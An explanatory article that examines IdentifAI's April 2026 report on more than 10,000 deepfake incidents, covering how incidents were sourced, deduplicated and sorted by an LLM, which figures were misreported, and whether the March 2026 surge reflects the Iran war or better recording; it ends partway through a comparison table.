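# IdentifAI's April 2026 report on deepfake incidents: what it counted and what it shows

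## What did the IdentifAI report find, and what was wrongly attributed to it?

A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to make it appear that something happened when it did not. In April 2026 IdentifAI, an Italian company that sells deepfake detection software, published an analysis of more than 10,000 deepfake incidents from January 2020 to March 2026. It counted 3,165 incidents in March 2026 alone and put the political share at 24.6%. A short summary that has since circulated omits the month and gives the political share as a third. It also says the report found that the public cannot tell deepfakes from the real thing, but that claim comes from other organisations' surveys.

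Writers define "deepfake" differently. The law firm Steptoe, in *AI Tech Evolution Poses Rising Business and Political Risks*, applies the word to images, videos and audio that people manipulate with AI, "usually to resemble or mimic a real person". A broader definition also covers a fabricated photograph of a bombed street with nobody in it. Neither definition requires an intent to deceive, and often there is none. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, found that deceptive items are only a fraction of the political deepfakes circulating online, even during elections. Synthetic media is a wider category still, covering any text, image, audio or video that AI wholly or partly made, including an advertisement that deceives nobody.

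An incident is one recorded use of a deepfake in the real world, but what counts as one use depends on who keeps the record. The AI Incident Database's *Electoral integrity*, a page in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has a single entry for the manipulated media in Turkey's 2023 presidential election, with 22 reports attached. Counting news reports would give 22 for the same events, and counting individual videos would give another number. *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026), from a similar monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), puts a number of fake campaign videos in one entry. That monitor also separates incidents, in which AI has contributed to harm, from hazards, in which it could. A count of incidents can therefore differ from the number of deepfakes, and two counts are hard to compare unless both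 record keepers have published their counting rules.

### The company and its business

Marco Ramilli and Marco Castaldo founded IdentifAI in 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Anti-Fraud Technology Arrives* (2025), a press article that the company reprints on its website, Ramilli traces the idea to a taxi ride during which friends called to ask about a photograph of the Pope in a designer puffer jacket. The picture was AI-generated, and Ramilli was struck that people kept arguing about it after the Vatican had denied it.

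Both founders came from cybersecurity, where they had built up a business together before starting IdentifAI. Ramilli researched the security of electronic voting for the US government during his doctorate, according to IdentifAI's *Marco Ramilli*, a profile on the company's site, and founded the Italian security firm Yoroi in 2015. Castaldo spent years in banking and venture capital before running Cybaze, the group to which Yoroi belonged. Tinexta Cyber, a larger company, later bought Yoroi, according to IdentifAI's *Marco Castaldo*.

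IdentifAI first raised €2.2 million, then another €5 million in July 2025 in a round that the venture capital firm United Ventures (2025) led and announced. The money was for expansion in Europe and the United States and for further work on the detector. Biometric Update's *Deepfake detection firms unveil €5M funding round, anti-spoof tool and new CTO* reported the deal next to news from three of IdentifAI's many competitors, Keyless, Reality Defender and Pindrop, which sell defences against faked faces or voices.

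IdentifAI's product takes an image, video or voice recording and returns a probability that AI made or altered it. In IdentifAI's *The Italian Idea to Detect Deepfake Photos and Videos* (2025), another reprinted article, Ramilli describes 36 models that look for statistical patterns in the pixels and ignore what the picture depicts, including flaws a person would look for, such as a mangled hand. Each model gives its own probability, and a set of rules then selects the model that seems most reliable for that item. The company reports 88% accuracy in an international competition and 94% in later tests of its own. Neither figure shows how often the software flags a genuine photograph as fake, because accuracy combines false alarms with missed fakes. The article about the Pope's jacket puts accuracy at close to 100%, which is more than Ramilli claims. He advises customers not to block anything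 automatically unless the probability exceeds 97%, and to keep a human check at the end.

Banks and insurers are the obvious customers. Ramilli also mentions maintenance work, where people had used doctored photographs to invent reports. By October 2026 the company was offering businesses a checking service over WhatsApp, as Ramilli told il Giornale in *Ha fatto bene* (2026). The user forwards a suspicious recording or image and receives the probability that it is artificial.

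IdentifAI therefore has a direct commercial interest in the problem it measures. The 2025 funding announcement described an AI market "in urgent need of deepfake detection tech" and supported this with a Deloitte survey in which nearly 70% of respondents familiar with generative AI worried that others could use it to deceive them. Tech.eu's *IdentifAI raises €5M to tackle the rise of deepfakes* (2025) repeated the survey figures and the founders' quotations largely as the investors had supplied them. Ramilli was already predicting that the amount of manipulated content would "skyrocket". When the incident count appeared the following spring, he concluded from it that institutions must build detection, the product IdentifAI sells, into their systems.

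None of this makes the count wrong. IdentifAI used public sources rather than its customers' data, so an outsider could in principle repeat the count using the same rules. But the company also decided what to include, and a broader rule produces a higher count, which helps its business.

### What IdentifAI counted

Three articles give the report's figures. Williams (2026) published the fullest summary, *Deepfake report finds US & X lead global incidents*, on 14 April. Biometric Update published *Deepfakes are a weapon of mass manipulation* a day later, and Digiday published *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* at the end of the month. The articles' figures agree wherever they overlap, apart from some rounding of the total.

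| What IdentifAI counted | Figure | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents, January 2020 to March 2026 | more than 10,000 | Williams |
| Incidents in January 2020 | 4 | Digiday |
| Incidents in March 2026 | 3,165 | Digiday |
| Political manipulation | 24.6% | Williams; Biometric Update |
| Fraud | 20.1% | Williams; Biometric Update |
| Video | 45.6% | all three |
| Mixed formats | 25.2% | all three |
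| Still images | 17.4% | all three |
| Voice cloning | 10.5% | all three |
| Text | 1.3% | Digiday |
| United States | 46.9% | all three |
| United Kingdom | 8.2% | all three |
| India | 7.2% | all three |
| Israel | 6.6% | all three |
| Iran | 2.9% | Williams; Biometric Update |
| South Korea | 2.1% | Williams |
| Australia | 1.8% | Williams |

The five formats add up to exactly 100%, so IdentifAI evidently assigned each incident to only one. Voice cloning, in which software imitates a particular person's speech, may therefore be more common than 10.5% suggests, since a fake video with a cloned voice would probably count as video or mixed. The dataset also includes text-only incidents, which are synthetic media but not deepfakes in the usual sense, though at 1.3% they hardly affect the total.

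The country shares are harder to interpret. The seven named countries account for 75.7% of incidents. Biometric Update calls the United States the most "targeted" country, while Digiday describes the incidents as occurring there. The two can differ, so a fake video of an Israeli minister that circulates mainly among Americans could be counted under either country. IdentifAI also drew on English-language media reports, which would raise the American and British shares regardless of the true distribution.

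The biggest gap in the three articles is what most of the incidents were about. Political manipulation and fraud together make up 44.7% of the incidents, and none of the articles describes the other 55% or so, which is more than 5,500 incidents. The undescribed share could be larger if IdentifAI counted some incidents under both headings. A fake video of a prime minister recommending an investment scheme, for example, could easily fit both.

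The published figures show what rather less than half of the dataset is about, but there are a few hints about the rest. Williams calls political manipulation "one of the largest categories", so there may be another of similar size. Ramilli said of the findings that deepfakes had become tools for "large-scale extortion and disinformation", but no article gives a share for extortion. In a competing vendor's count, Resemble AI's *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026), 20% of incidents involved sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. If IdentifAI's dataset is similar, which is only a guess, sexual material would be about as common in it as fraud.

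Biometric Update called the report IdentifAI's first "Deepfake Intelligence Report", which suggests that the company planned a series. No second edition seems to have followed by early December 2026, so the April figures are still the ones to use for incident counts. IdentifAI has continued to issue warnings. In October, *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) reported one about fake voices and videos, alongside the news that fraudsters using AI impersonation had taken €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram.

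### Where the common summary goes wrong

Digiday reported 3,165 incidents "in March 2026 alone". Without the date, that figure could be mistaken for the total for more than six years, which is about three times as large. The mistake would also hide how unusual March 2026 was, with nearly a third of all incidents in the 75-month dataset. The other 74 months had roughly 6,800 between them, or a little over 90 a month on average. Deepfakes may have surged that spring, or IdentifAI may have become better at finding them.

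The claim that a third of incidents were political comes from a Biometric Update subheading, "Political manipulation makes for one third of deepfake incidents". The passage below it gives the share as "nearly a quarter (24.6 percent)". Williams had published the same 24.6% the day before, so that figure is clearly the right one. On a total of 10,000, the difference is nearly 900 incidents.

It is unclear how the subheading came about. A reader checking it could easily mistake a different "third" for support, because Digiday reports that more than a third of the deepfakes spread through social media. That figure describes where the deepfakes spread, not what they were about, so it would include a fraudulent investment video on a social network but not a faked campaign advertisement on television.

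The claim that most people cannot spot deepfakes has the weakest connection to IdentifAI's work. It comes from the headline of the same Biometric Update article, which opens by citing the IdentifAI report and moves in the next sentence to people's struggles to recognise fakes. Someone reading quickly would assume that both came from one study. The evidence, given further down, is a survey of fraud managers for the credit-data company Experian and a survey of internet users for two German public bodies. Both surveys asked people about their experiences, habits and opinions.

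IdentifAI's count could not have supported the claim in any case. An incident entered the dataset only if a news report or social media post identified it as synthetic, so the dataset leaves out fakes that nobody recognised. It also does not record whether the people who saw a fake believed it. To measure how well people detect deepfakes, a researcher has to show them a mixture of real and fake items and record their answers.

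Ramilli does hold the view in the headline. In the October interview with il Giornale, he said people recognise an artificial video 22% of the time, even when warned. He attributed this to "research" without naming a study, and none of the three articles on the April report mentions such a figure.

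## How were the incidents found and sorted?

IdentifAI collected its incidents from news articles and social media posts. It then used a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, to sort them, and turned the results into percentages. The fullest published account of these steps, by Williams, is four sentences long. It shows where errors could enter, but rarely how large they were.

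### Which incidents could enter the dataset

The company used what Williams calls "public indicators" and left out its customers' data. That was sensible, because records from banks and insurers would probably have exaggerated fraud.

An incident counted only if someone had used the deepfake in the real world, which rules out laboratory demonstrations. It also needed either English-language media coverage or an explicit mention of synthetic media on a social media platform.

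The language condition favours American and British incidents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes what an English-language search can miss. Atherton edits the AI Incident Database and, in early 2026, searched news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and the rest of south-eastern Europe. The searches found cases missing from the database, some of them years old. They included a 2023 Croatian scam that used the likeness of the footballer Luka Modrić and an Albanian video in which a well-known doctor and a journalist appeared to promote a "miracle" cream. Scams like these rely on faces that local people trust, so the foreign press has little reason to cover them.

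*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a much larger dataset of news in several languages about AI-related harms of all kinds, gives some idea of how much the choice of sources matters. Of its roughly 265,000 reports of specific events, about 177,000 came from a single Chinese-language collection and about 80,000 from an English archive. The Chinese collection consisted of negative news about AI to begin with, so these figures don't show that China has twice as many incidents. But an English-only version of the dataset would have placed most of the incidents outside China. Zhang and colleagues advise anyone comparing countries to publish the mix of sources alongside the counts. None of the three articles on IdentifAI's report gives its mix of sources. It is also unclear whether the English requirement applied to social media posts, and the bias would be weaker if it did not.

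Social media posts bring a different problem, because an "explicit mention" of synthetic media could be a careful debunking or a stranger replying "this is AI" to a genuine video. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of how people on X reacted to disputed footage from Sudan, had to separate confirmed deepfakes from perceived ones and from authentic recordings. The researchers eventually dropped the posts about the rumoured death of the paramilitary leader Hemedti because they could not easily trace who had first called the footage of him fake, and opinion about the claim had shifted over time.

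The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, an academic collection that mainly covers the United States, uses human coders to deal with this. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024) explain in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* that the coders record how the person sharing an item presented it and, separately, whether an outside source has verified it. The database therefore includes authentic images that people wrongly called deepfakes, with a label saying so. Requiring verification leaves far fewer items. When Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the database to test detection software in *Fit for Purpose?*, they kept only items with outside verification and expert labels, which left 232 images and 173 videos from nearly eight years.

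If IdentifAI had no such check, some of its incidents will be cases in which someone called a real recording a deepfake, since a search for mentions of deepfakes would pick these up just as readily. Such accusations can be serious. Walker and colleagues cite Gabon, where the accusation that a video was a deepfake helped to bring about a coup attempt.

### How one clip could become ten incidents

Suppose a fake video shows a British finance minister recommending an investment app. It first appears on Facebook, where a user comments that it is AI-generated. Three people on X and one on TikTok repost it with the same warning. A newspaper publishes an article about it, which a sister site republishes word for word. All of this happens within two days. Over the next fortnight, a fact-checking site reviews the clip, an Indian newspaper reports on a version dubbed into Hindi, and a radio station's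 website reports that fraudsters are sending out the soundtrack as a voice message.

There are now ten public traces of the clip, five on social media and five in the news, and all of them could satisfy IdentifAI's conditions. The number of incidents depends on deduplication, which means merging several reports of the same event so that it counts once:

- Merging everything about the fake minister and the app gives one incident.
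- Counting each version separately gives three: the original, the Hindi version and the voice message.
- Merging only the reports from the first few days gives four, because each of the three later articles becomes an incident of its own.
- Merging nothing gives ten.

The sorting would also vary by article. One about the minister's denial might be classed as political manipulation, and one about the victims' losses as fraud. The Indian report could add to India's total, and the radio station's report to the voice-cloning total.

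Most of these rules are defensible. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved the question of whether repeated occurrences should count as one incident or many. The third rule resembles what happens in the OECD's monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the system adds articles to an event for four days, and later ones are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". Word-for-word copies are also common. Williams's article on the IdentifAI report appeared with the same text on SecurityBrief UK and IT Brief UK, so a program that counted web addresses would find two reports.

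Reports typically outnumber incidents by about five to one. The copy of the AI Incident Database used in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) had 6,787 reports of 1,405 incidents, or 4.8 each. Zhang and colleagues got almost the same ratio when their software merged 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. If IdentifAI's 10,000 incidents were unmerged reports, they might represent only about 2,000 events. The articles call them incidents, so some reports were probably merged, but the articles do not describe any merging.

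Even a careful automatic method can miscount incidents. Zhang and colleagues' software first looks for reports with similar wording or event details, then estimates whether each pair describes the same event. A report joins an incident only if it matches every report already there. On test data in which people had identified 351 incidents, the software produced 476, an overcount of 36%. The researchers had also tried a looser rule, under which a report could join by matching any one report in the group, but it grouped more than 260,000 reports as one incident.

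Deepfake counts have shown similar swings. Resemble AI's *Q3 2025 Deepfake Incident Report* (2025) gave 2,031 unique incidents for one quarter, but the company's later *2025 Deepfake Threat Report* gave 1,567 for the whole year. The most likely explanation is a change in the counting rules.

### What the language model did

IdentifAI used an LLM classifier to extract the names of people and organisations, identify the format, and put each incident into a category such as political manipulation or fraud. The classifier presumably worked from text, in which case it relied on the journalist or social media user who wrote about a clip to have judged it fake. None of the articles mentions IdentifAI running its own detector on the clips.

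This kind of classifier must also separate reports of an event from general discussion of a danger. Zhang and colleagues had people label a sample of 2,000 news articles about AI, of which 193 reported a specific harmful event and 407 discussed risks more generally. Their LLM found 76% of the event reports, and about a tenth of the articles it classified as event reports were misclassified.

The OECD's monitor made this mistake with IdentifAI itself. In May 2025 several Italian outlets ran articles in which Ramilli warned about real-time deepfakes in video calls. The resulting OECD entry, *Real-Time AI Deepfakes Pose Growing Fraud Risk* (2025), is labelled an "AI incident". The automatic explanation is that the articles' data on the number of incidents showed that harm was occurring. The entry also contains an article about the law on election fakes and one about a Taylor Swift deepfake,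 which therefore did not get its own entry.

### How well such classifiers perform

The closest published comparison is the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which uses an LLM to sort the reports in the AI Incident Database. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the model first summarises each incident and assigns it to risk categories. It then rates the severity of the harm without seeing the original reports, because commentary in them had led to errors. It records a short reason for every decision so that people can trace mistakes. Early spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

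MIT has since run a more formal test, reported in its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two experts independently classified ten incidents in five ways and then settled their disagreements. The researchers compared eight LLMs' classifications with the agreed answers. For two of the five classifications, they measured agreement with a version of kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement between the two experts was only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the level of risk under the European Union's AI Act.

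Several models matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on severity, cause and the broad type of risk, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the AI Act levels. The researchers then rewrote the instructions, after which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the experts' level on all five classifications. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

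MIT says on its website that the tracker agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The test supports this, but the two experts often disagreed, so matching their level of agreement is a modest standard. The reported result also comes from the same ten incidents that the researchers used to improve the instructions, and for three of the classifications, changing a single answer moves the score by ten percentage points. MIT plans a larger study and advises treating the tracker's trends as indicative.

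Other tests give mixed results:

- *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* used an LLM to pick out incidents relevant to a particular question. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, the average kappa between the model and people was 0.69, compared with 0.56 between people. There were only a handful of human raters, and the researchers call the exercise a sanity check.
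- *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) found that ChatGPT's labels overlapped less with those of human coders (about 0.55) than the coders' labels did with each other (0.71). Models have improved a great deal since.
- *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three LLMs vote on 6,639 incidents, mostly security problems. Its counts for harms described in a journalistic style, which include deepfake misuse, rest on weaker measurement than its security counts.
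- Zhang and colleagues tested finer categories, of which fraud was one. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model assigns wrong labels or misses right ones. Models that had only written instructions scored 0.10 or less. After extra training on labelled examples, two models scored 0.56 and 0.58.

The low scores in the last test do not apply directly to IdentifAI, because choosing among 25 labels, with several allowed per incident, is much harder than telling a political fake from a fraudulent one. A good recent model with clear instructions can probably do the simpler task about as consistently as people. But no published test covers IdentifAI's model or its categories, and moderate error rates could distort the reported shares. If the classifier missed one in ten political incidents and labelled one in ten of the others political, a measured share of 24.6% would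 correspond to a true share of about 18%.

### What the percentages can correct

According to Williams, IdentifAI's last step was to apply "percentage-based statistical modelling" to reduce distortions from raw volume counts. This is not a standard term, and it may mean only that the company published shares instead of totals. Shares make it easier to compare a busy month with a quiet one, but they don't correct any bias in how the incidents were selected. For example, if 50 American deepfakes had four reports each and 50 from other countries had one each, counting every report separately would give the United States 200 out of 250, or 80%, when its true share is 50%.

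The phrase could also mean that IdentifAI weighted the data, for example to stop one heavily reported event from dominating. Weighting might well improve the shares, but a weighted share isn't a simple proportion of the incidents, so multiplying 24.6% by 10,000 might not give the number of political incidents in the dataset.

The three articles leave both readings open. They also omit most of what an outsider would need to check the count, although IdentifAI may give more detail in the report itself. The other projects disclose considerably more:

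| | IdentifAI, in the three articles | MIT tracker | OECD monitor | RiskNet (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident records | None; media sources anonymous | Public | Public | Sample public, the rest on request |
| Model used for sorting | Unnamed | Claude Sonnet 4 at the time of the test | Three OpenAI models | A Qwen3 model with extra training |
| Deduplication rule | Unknown | Uses the AI Incident Database's incidents | Public | Public |
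| Error rates or agreement with people | None | Ten-incident test | None in its methodology | Tests of each main step |

The missing deduplication rule is the most serious gap, because the choice of rule could change the total severalfold. A few hundred incident records, with links to the original posts and articles, would let an outsider estimate how many are duplicates and how many are misclassified.

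### Does X carry half of all deepfakes?

The report's best-known platform figure is 51.2% for X, formerly Twitter. Digiday describes this as X's share of the social media platforms on which incidents were "identified, spread or discussed". Only "more than a third" of the deepfakes spread through social media. Biometric Update likewise gives the figure as a share "among top social media sources". Williams calls it X's share of "incident propagation", which could be misread as half of all deepfakes.

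Multiplying the two figures gives a share of all incidents. Digiday does not give the exact proportion for social media, so the table below shows results for both one third and 40%. The calculation assumes that IdentifAI assigned each incident to a single platform.

| Platform | Share of social media incidents | Share of all incidents, if a third spread on social media | Share of all incidents, if 40% did |
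|---|---|---|---|
| X | 51.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% |
| TikTok | 21.1% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| YouTube | 10.0% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Facebook | 8.2% | 2.7% | 3.3% |

X's share of all incidents is therefore probably between a sixth and a fifth. Traditional news media distributed less than 1%, according to Digiday. The remaining incidents could be more than half of the total, and none of the articles explains how they spread. They may include phone calls, video meetings and fraudulent websites, or cases where the source did not mention a channel.

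It is also doubtful whether the 51.2% measures spread at all, because Digiday's wording covers platforms where people only discussed a deepfake. In the invented example, the minister's video started on Facebook, but X would get three of the five social media traces, or 60%, even though all three were warnings.

Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, where 46.2% of the videos and most of the images came from X. Both datasets are probably biased towards platforms with public posts that journalists can cite, though X may really be the main platform for political deepfakes. Walker and colleagues built the database mainly from English-language posts and popular news sites, starting with reports of prominent deepfakes and following the links.

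Posts on X are also easy to collect in bulk. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* used a commercial tool to extract the top 80 to 100 comments on each post it studied. Nobody outside a private WhatsApp group can do the same with its messages. To compare how far deepfakes spread on each platform, IdentifAI would need to know how many people saw them, and the articles give no such figures. Williams reports only that WhatsApp, Telegram and Instagram had smaller shares. A search of public material would find a smaller share on WhatsApp however many deepfakes people were forwarding in private.

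## Did deepfakes really multiply from four a month to 3,165?

IdentifAI's monthly count of deepfake incidents rose from 4 in January 2020 to 3,165 in March 2026, a 791-fold increase. Deepfakes became more common over those years, but the two figures are a poor guide to how much, because the starting number is tiny and the final month is an extreme outlier in the dataset.

### What the two figures imply

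A count that grows 791-fold in the 74 months from January 2020 to March 2026 has to rise by an average of 9.4% a month. At that rate, it doubles every 7.7 months and roughly triples every year.

However, steady growth would have produced a much larger dataset. Starting from 4 incidents a month and adding 9.4% each month gives about 36,700 incidents over the whole period, while IdentifAI's dataset has little more than 10,000. The monthly count must therefore have been well below the steady-growth path for most of the period and risen steeply near the end.

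Given a total of 10,000 incidents, March 2026 had 34 times as many as the average earlier month. If the monthly count had grown steadily from 4 until February 2026, it would have reached about 430 that month and then jumped sevenfold in March. The rise may have been less abrupt, because January and February could also have been very high, but at most two earlier months could have matched March without pushing the total above 10,000.

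That total is approximate, but even if the true figure were 11,000, March's count would still have been 30 times the average of the other months.

The 791-fold figure is sensitive to small changes in the January 2020 count, which was only four incidents. One more incident that month would make it 633-fold, and one fewer would make it 1,055-fold. The same changes would only move the average monthly growth rate between 9.1% and 9.9%, so that rate is the better summary, though it doesn't mean that growth was steady.

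March also strongly affects every percentage given for 2020 to 2026, because it supplies nearly a third of the incidents. For example, the report classes 24.6% of all incidents as political. If half of March's incidents were political, the share in all the earlier months together was only about 13%, but if a tenth were, it was about 31%. Both cases give 24.6% overall, so we can't tell from the published figure whether politics was a large or a small part of the problem before March.

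### Real growth and better recording

A count can rise because there are more deepfakes or because more of them reach the record. A simple formula separates the two:

**recorded incidents = actual incidents × chance of becoming public × chance of being called a deepfake × chance of being captured**

Each chance applies only to the incidents that passed the previous stage. A fake voice message that a family never mentions fails at "becoming public". A fake video that everyone believes fails at "being called a deepfake". An incident that only a Croatian newspaper reports may fail at "being captured", because IdentifAI relies on English-language coverage.

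Because the chances multiply, modest improvements at each stage add up to a large effect. In this invented example, the real number of incidents grows tenfold and each chance doubles:

| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 100 | 1,000 | ×10 |
| Chance of becoming public | 20% | 40% | ×2 |
| Chance of being called a deepfake | 25% | 50% | ×2 |
| Chance of being captured | 40% | 80% | ×2 |
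| Recorded incidents | 2 | 160 | ×80 |

The record shows an eightyfold rise, eight times the real one. If the same doublings had occurred in IdentifAI's data, the recorded 791-fold rise would reflect a real rise of about 99-fold.

The chance that an incident would end up in IdentifAI's dataset very probably rose over time, though nobody has measured it. The company did not exist until 2024, so it must have reconstructed the earlier years from articles and posts that were still online. It could collect incidents from March 2026 almost as they happened, before users or platforms deleted the posts. People have also become quicker to suspect AI in strange videos, which raises the chance that someone identifies a fake.

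Better recording can inflate growth only so much, though, because the chance of an incident being recorded can't exceed 100%. In the example, 2% of incidents were recorded at first, so even perfect recording could inflate the growth only 50-fold. If IdentifAI had started from the same 2%, better recording would leave at least a sixteenfold rise unexplained.

Duplicates could explain some of that remainder. The formula is correct only if each captured incident enters the dataset once. If the company failed to merge repeated reports, the formula must also include the average number of records per incident, which has no upper limit. A war that dominates the news for a month would raise that average sharply.

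### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, so March was the first full month of the war. By 4 March, Shayan Sardarizadeh of the BBC's verification team thought the conflict might already have set a record for viral AI-made images and videos, according to the European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines*. Researchers also told the news agency AFP that the volume was far greater than in earlier wars, according to Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026).

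Much of the material showed attacks that had not happened. One video showed a rocket hitting the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, and others showed captured American soldiers or an Israeli city in ruins. Some fakes came from official accounts. The Iranian embassy in Austria published an image of a blood-spattered schoolbag after a real, deadly attack on a school in Minab, and Google's detection tool identified the image as made with Google's own AI. The Israeli prime minister's account posted real footage of Benjamin Netanyahu with a synthetic voice addressing Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak.

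Estimates of how many such fakes there were differ enormously, mainly because people counted different things:

- By 13 March the British fact-checking charity Full Fact had identified eight AI-generated images and at least 15 real videos with false captions, according to Full Fact's *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026).
- Thompson (2026), in *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, a New York Times investigation, counted more than 110 unique AI-generated images and videos from two weeks. Copies of the same fake did not add to the total.
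- Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) put the number at more than 37,000 AI-generated or manipulated items in the first week, for a single pro-Iranian campaign. Cyabra sells software for finding such campaigns.

IdentifAI's 3,165 falls between the last two figures. It is far too high to be a count of distinct war fakes that journalists verified, and it would be low for a count of posts.

Israel and Iran, where most of the fighting took place, together account for 9.5% of all incidents, or about 950 if the country shares are simple proportions of the dataset. Even if all of those occurred in March, 70% of the month's incidents were recorded under other countries. The war can therefore explain most of the peak only if many of these other incidents were also war fakes. They could be, since a video of captured American soldiers would probably count under the United States.

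The best monthly comparison comes from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which surveys its network of fact-checking organisations each month. In EDMO's *Disinformation About the US–Israel War on Iran* (2026), 34 organisations reported 1,690 fact-checking articles for March. Of these, 665 (39%) concerned the war and 338 (20%) dealt with content that AI had created or altered. Some articles fall into both groups, but EDMO does not say how many.

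EDMO's *Rapport mensuel n° 57* (2026) counted 1,253 articles from 32 organisations in February, of which 17%, or about 210, were on AI content. The number of articles on AI content therefore rose by roughly 60% when the war began, which is a substantial increase in one month but far less than sevenfold. The 20% AI share only equalled the record from January, before the war.

These figures probably understate the surge. Fact-checking organisations have a fixed number of staff, so they can't publish ten times as many articles when ten times as many fakes appear. They also concentrate on items that are spreading widely. However, several organisations may check the same fake, which would inflate the count for a story that crossed borders.

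A worldwide sample shows even less of a jump. The image-checking website ImageWhisperer collects published fact-checks through a Google database, merges those about the same claim, and classifies them with an AI model. It runs more than 65 searches and favours results in English. Its *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) for March found that 313 of 943 claims (33%) involved AI. Its *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) found that 1,229 of 3,876 (32%) did from January to 1 June. The share in March was therefore close to the share for the longer period, even though military conflict was the most common subject that month.

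Most false claims about the war did not involve AI. The largest category in ImageWhisperer's March sample was old footage presented as new, with 208 claims. Fully AI-generated videos and images accounted for 199 claims combined.

### Better and cheaper generators

New software made it much easier to produce large numbers of fakes. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who studies deepfakes, describes the change in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (2025). Flickering or warped faces often revealed earlier fake videos, but newer models keep a person's face and movements consistent between frames. With tools such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3, a user can describe an idea, have a chatbot write the script, and get a finished video with sound within minutes.

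The effect on volume is clearest where people make fakes for money. The Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es found 550 TikTok accounts that had posted more than 5,800 AI-generated videos of protests that never happened, according to EFCSN, a European association of fact-checkers. The purpose was to attract enough viewers to qualify for TikTok payments. If IdentifAI had counted each video separately, this one operation would have made up more than half of its dataset. X also pays users based on how many views their posts get, and Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* identifies those payments as a direct incentive to post sensational fakes.

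Estimates of overall growth are less reliable. Lyu cites the security firm DeepStrike, which put the number of deepfakes online at about 500,000 in 2023 and 8 million in 2025. That sixteenfold rise averages 300% a year, but Lyu's article also gives annual growth of nearly 900%. A European Union report covered by Polskie Radio found that the use of AI in disinformation campaigns against the EU had risen by 259% compared with 2024.

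IdentifAI's long-run average, a tripling every year, is in the same range. The figures measure different things, and all three could reflect better recording as well as real growth. Rapid growth over several years still seems likely, but the size of the March jump needs a separate explanation.

Generators alone can't explain the peak. Sora 2 and Veo 3 were both available in 2025, months earlier. EDMO noted that people had already used AI extensively to exaggerate attacks during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Some of the fakes in March 2026 didn't require the latest software. The Belgian journalist who examined the Burj Khalifa video thought it came from a slightly older model, because the smoke and debris looked like a cartoon.

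More plausibly, the generators and the war together caused the increase. By early 2026 many people could make convincing footage cheaply, and the war gave them a subject with a worldwide audience. In earlier conflicts the same people might have reposted old videos. Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues (2026) describe a shift during the war from misused photographs and videos to AI-made imagery in *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center*, a running list of false claims kept by the news-rating company NewsGuard.

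### Press attention and false accusations

Press attention can change within days, unlike the generators. When a war dominates the news, journalists look harder for fakes, and social media users become more suspicious of what they see. Both raise the number of recorded incidents even if the number of actual incidents stays the same. The United States was also a combatant, which ensured heavy coverage in English.

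Barbara Whitaker, who runs verification at the Associated Press, told Digiday that misleading AI-generated material had increased during the war. Most of the increase was "AI slop", high-volume, low-quality content that is fairly easy to recognise. People are more likely to comment that a fake is AI when it is easy to recognise, so such fakes would enter a dataset like IdentifAI's more readily than convincing ones.

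Genuine footage attracted such comments too. In March a rumour spread that Netanyahu was dead and that the Israeli government was publishing AI-generated videos to hide it. On 15 March he joked about the rumour in a video, which people also called fake. The detection company GetReal Security found no sign of AI in it, according to Marchl and colleagues. EDMO listed the rumour among the four false stories that circulated most widely in the EU that month.

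Unless IdentifAI checked whether the footage was fake, posts about this rumour could have added many incidents to the March total. Some of the accusations came with what looked like technical evidence. Tech Policy Press' *How AI content detection is being weaponized in the Iran war* describes people using flawed analyses or invented visualisations to support a conclusion they had already reached.

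The counting rules could have mattered just as much. DW reported that in early March the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 photographs related to Iran from its database because it suspected that AI had altered some of them. This could be counted as one incident or as about 1,000, which would be nearly a third of IdentifAI's March figure.

### Did the peak last?

IdentifAI's published figures stop in March, but EDMO, ImageWhisperer and Resemble AI have monthly data for the following period. Resemble AI, a competing vendor, records publicly reported incidents in its *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database*. The Resemble AI figures below are the sums of the database's six attack categories.

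| 2026 | EDMO: fact-checks on AI content | EDMO: AI share | EDMO: share on the Iran war | ImageWhisperer: claims involving AI | Resemble AI: incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | – | 20% | – | – | 68 |
| February | about 210 | 17% | – | – | 111 |
| March | 338 | 20% | 39% | 313 | 124 |
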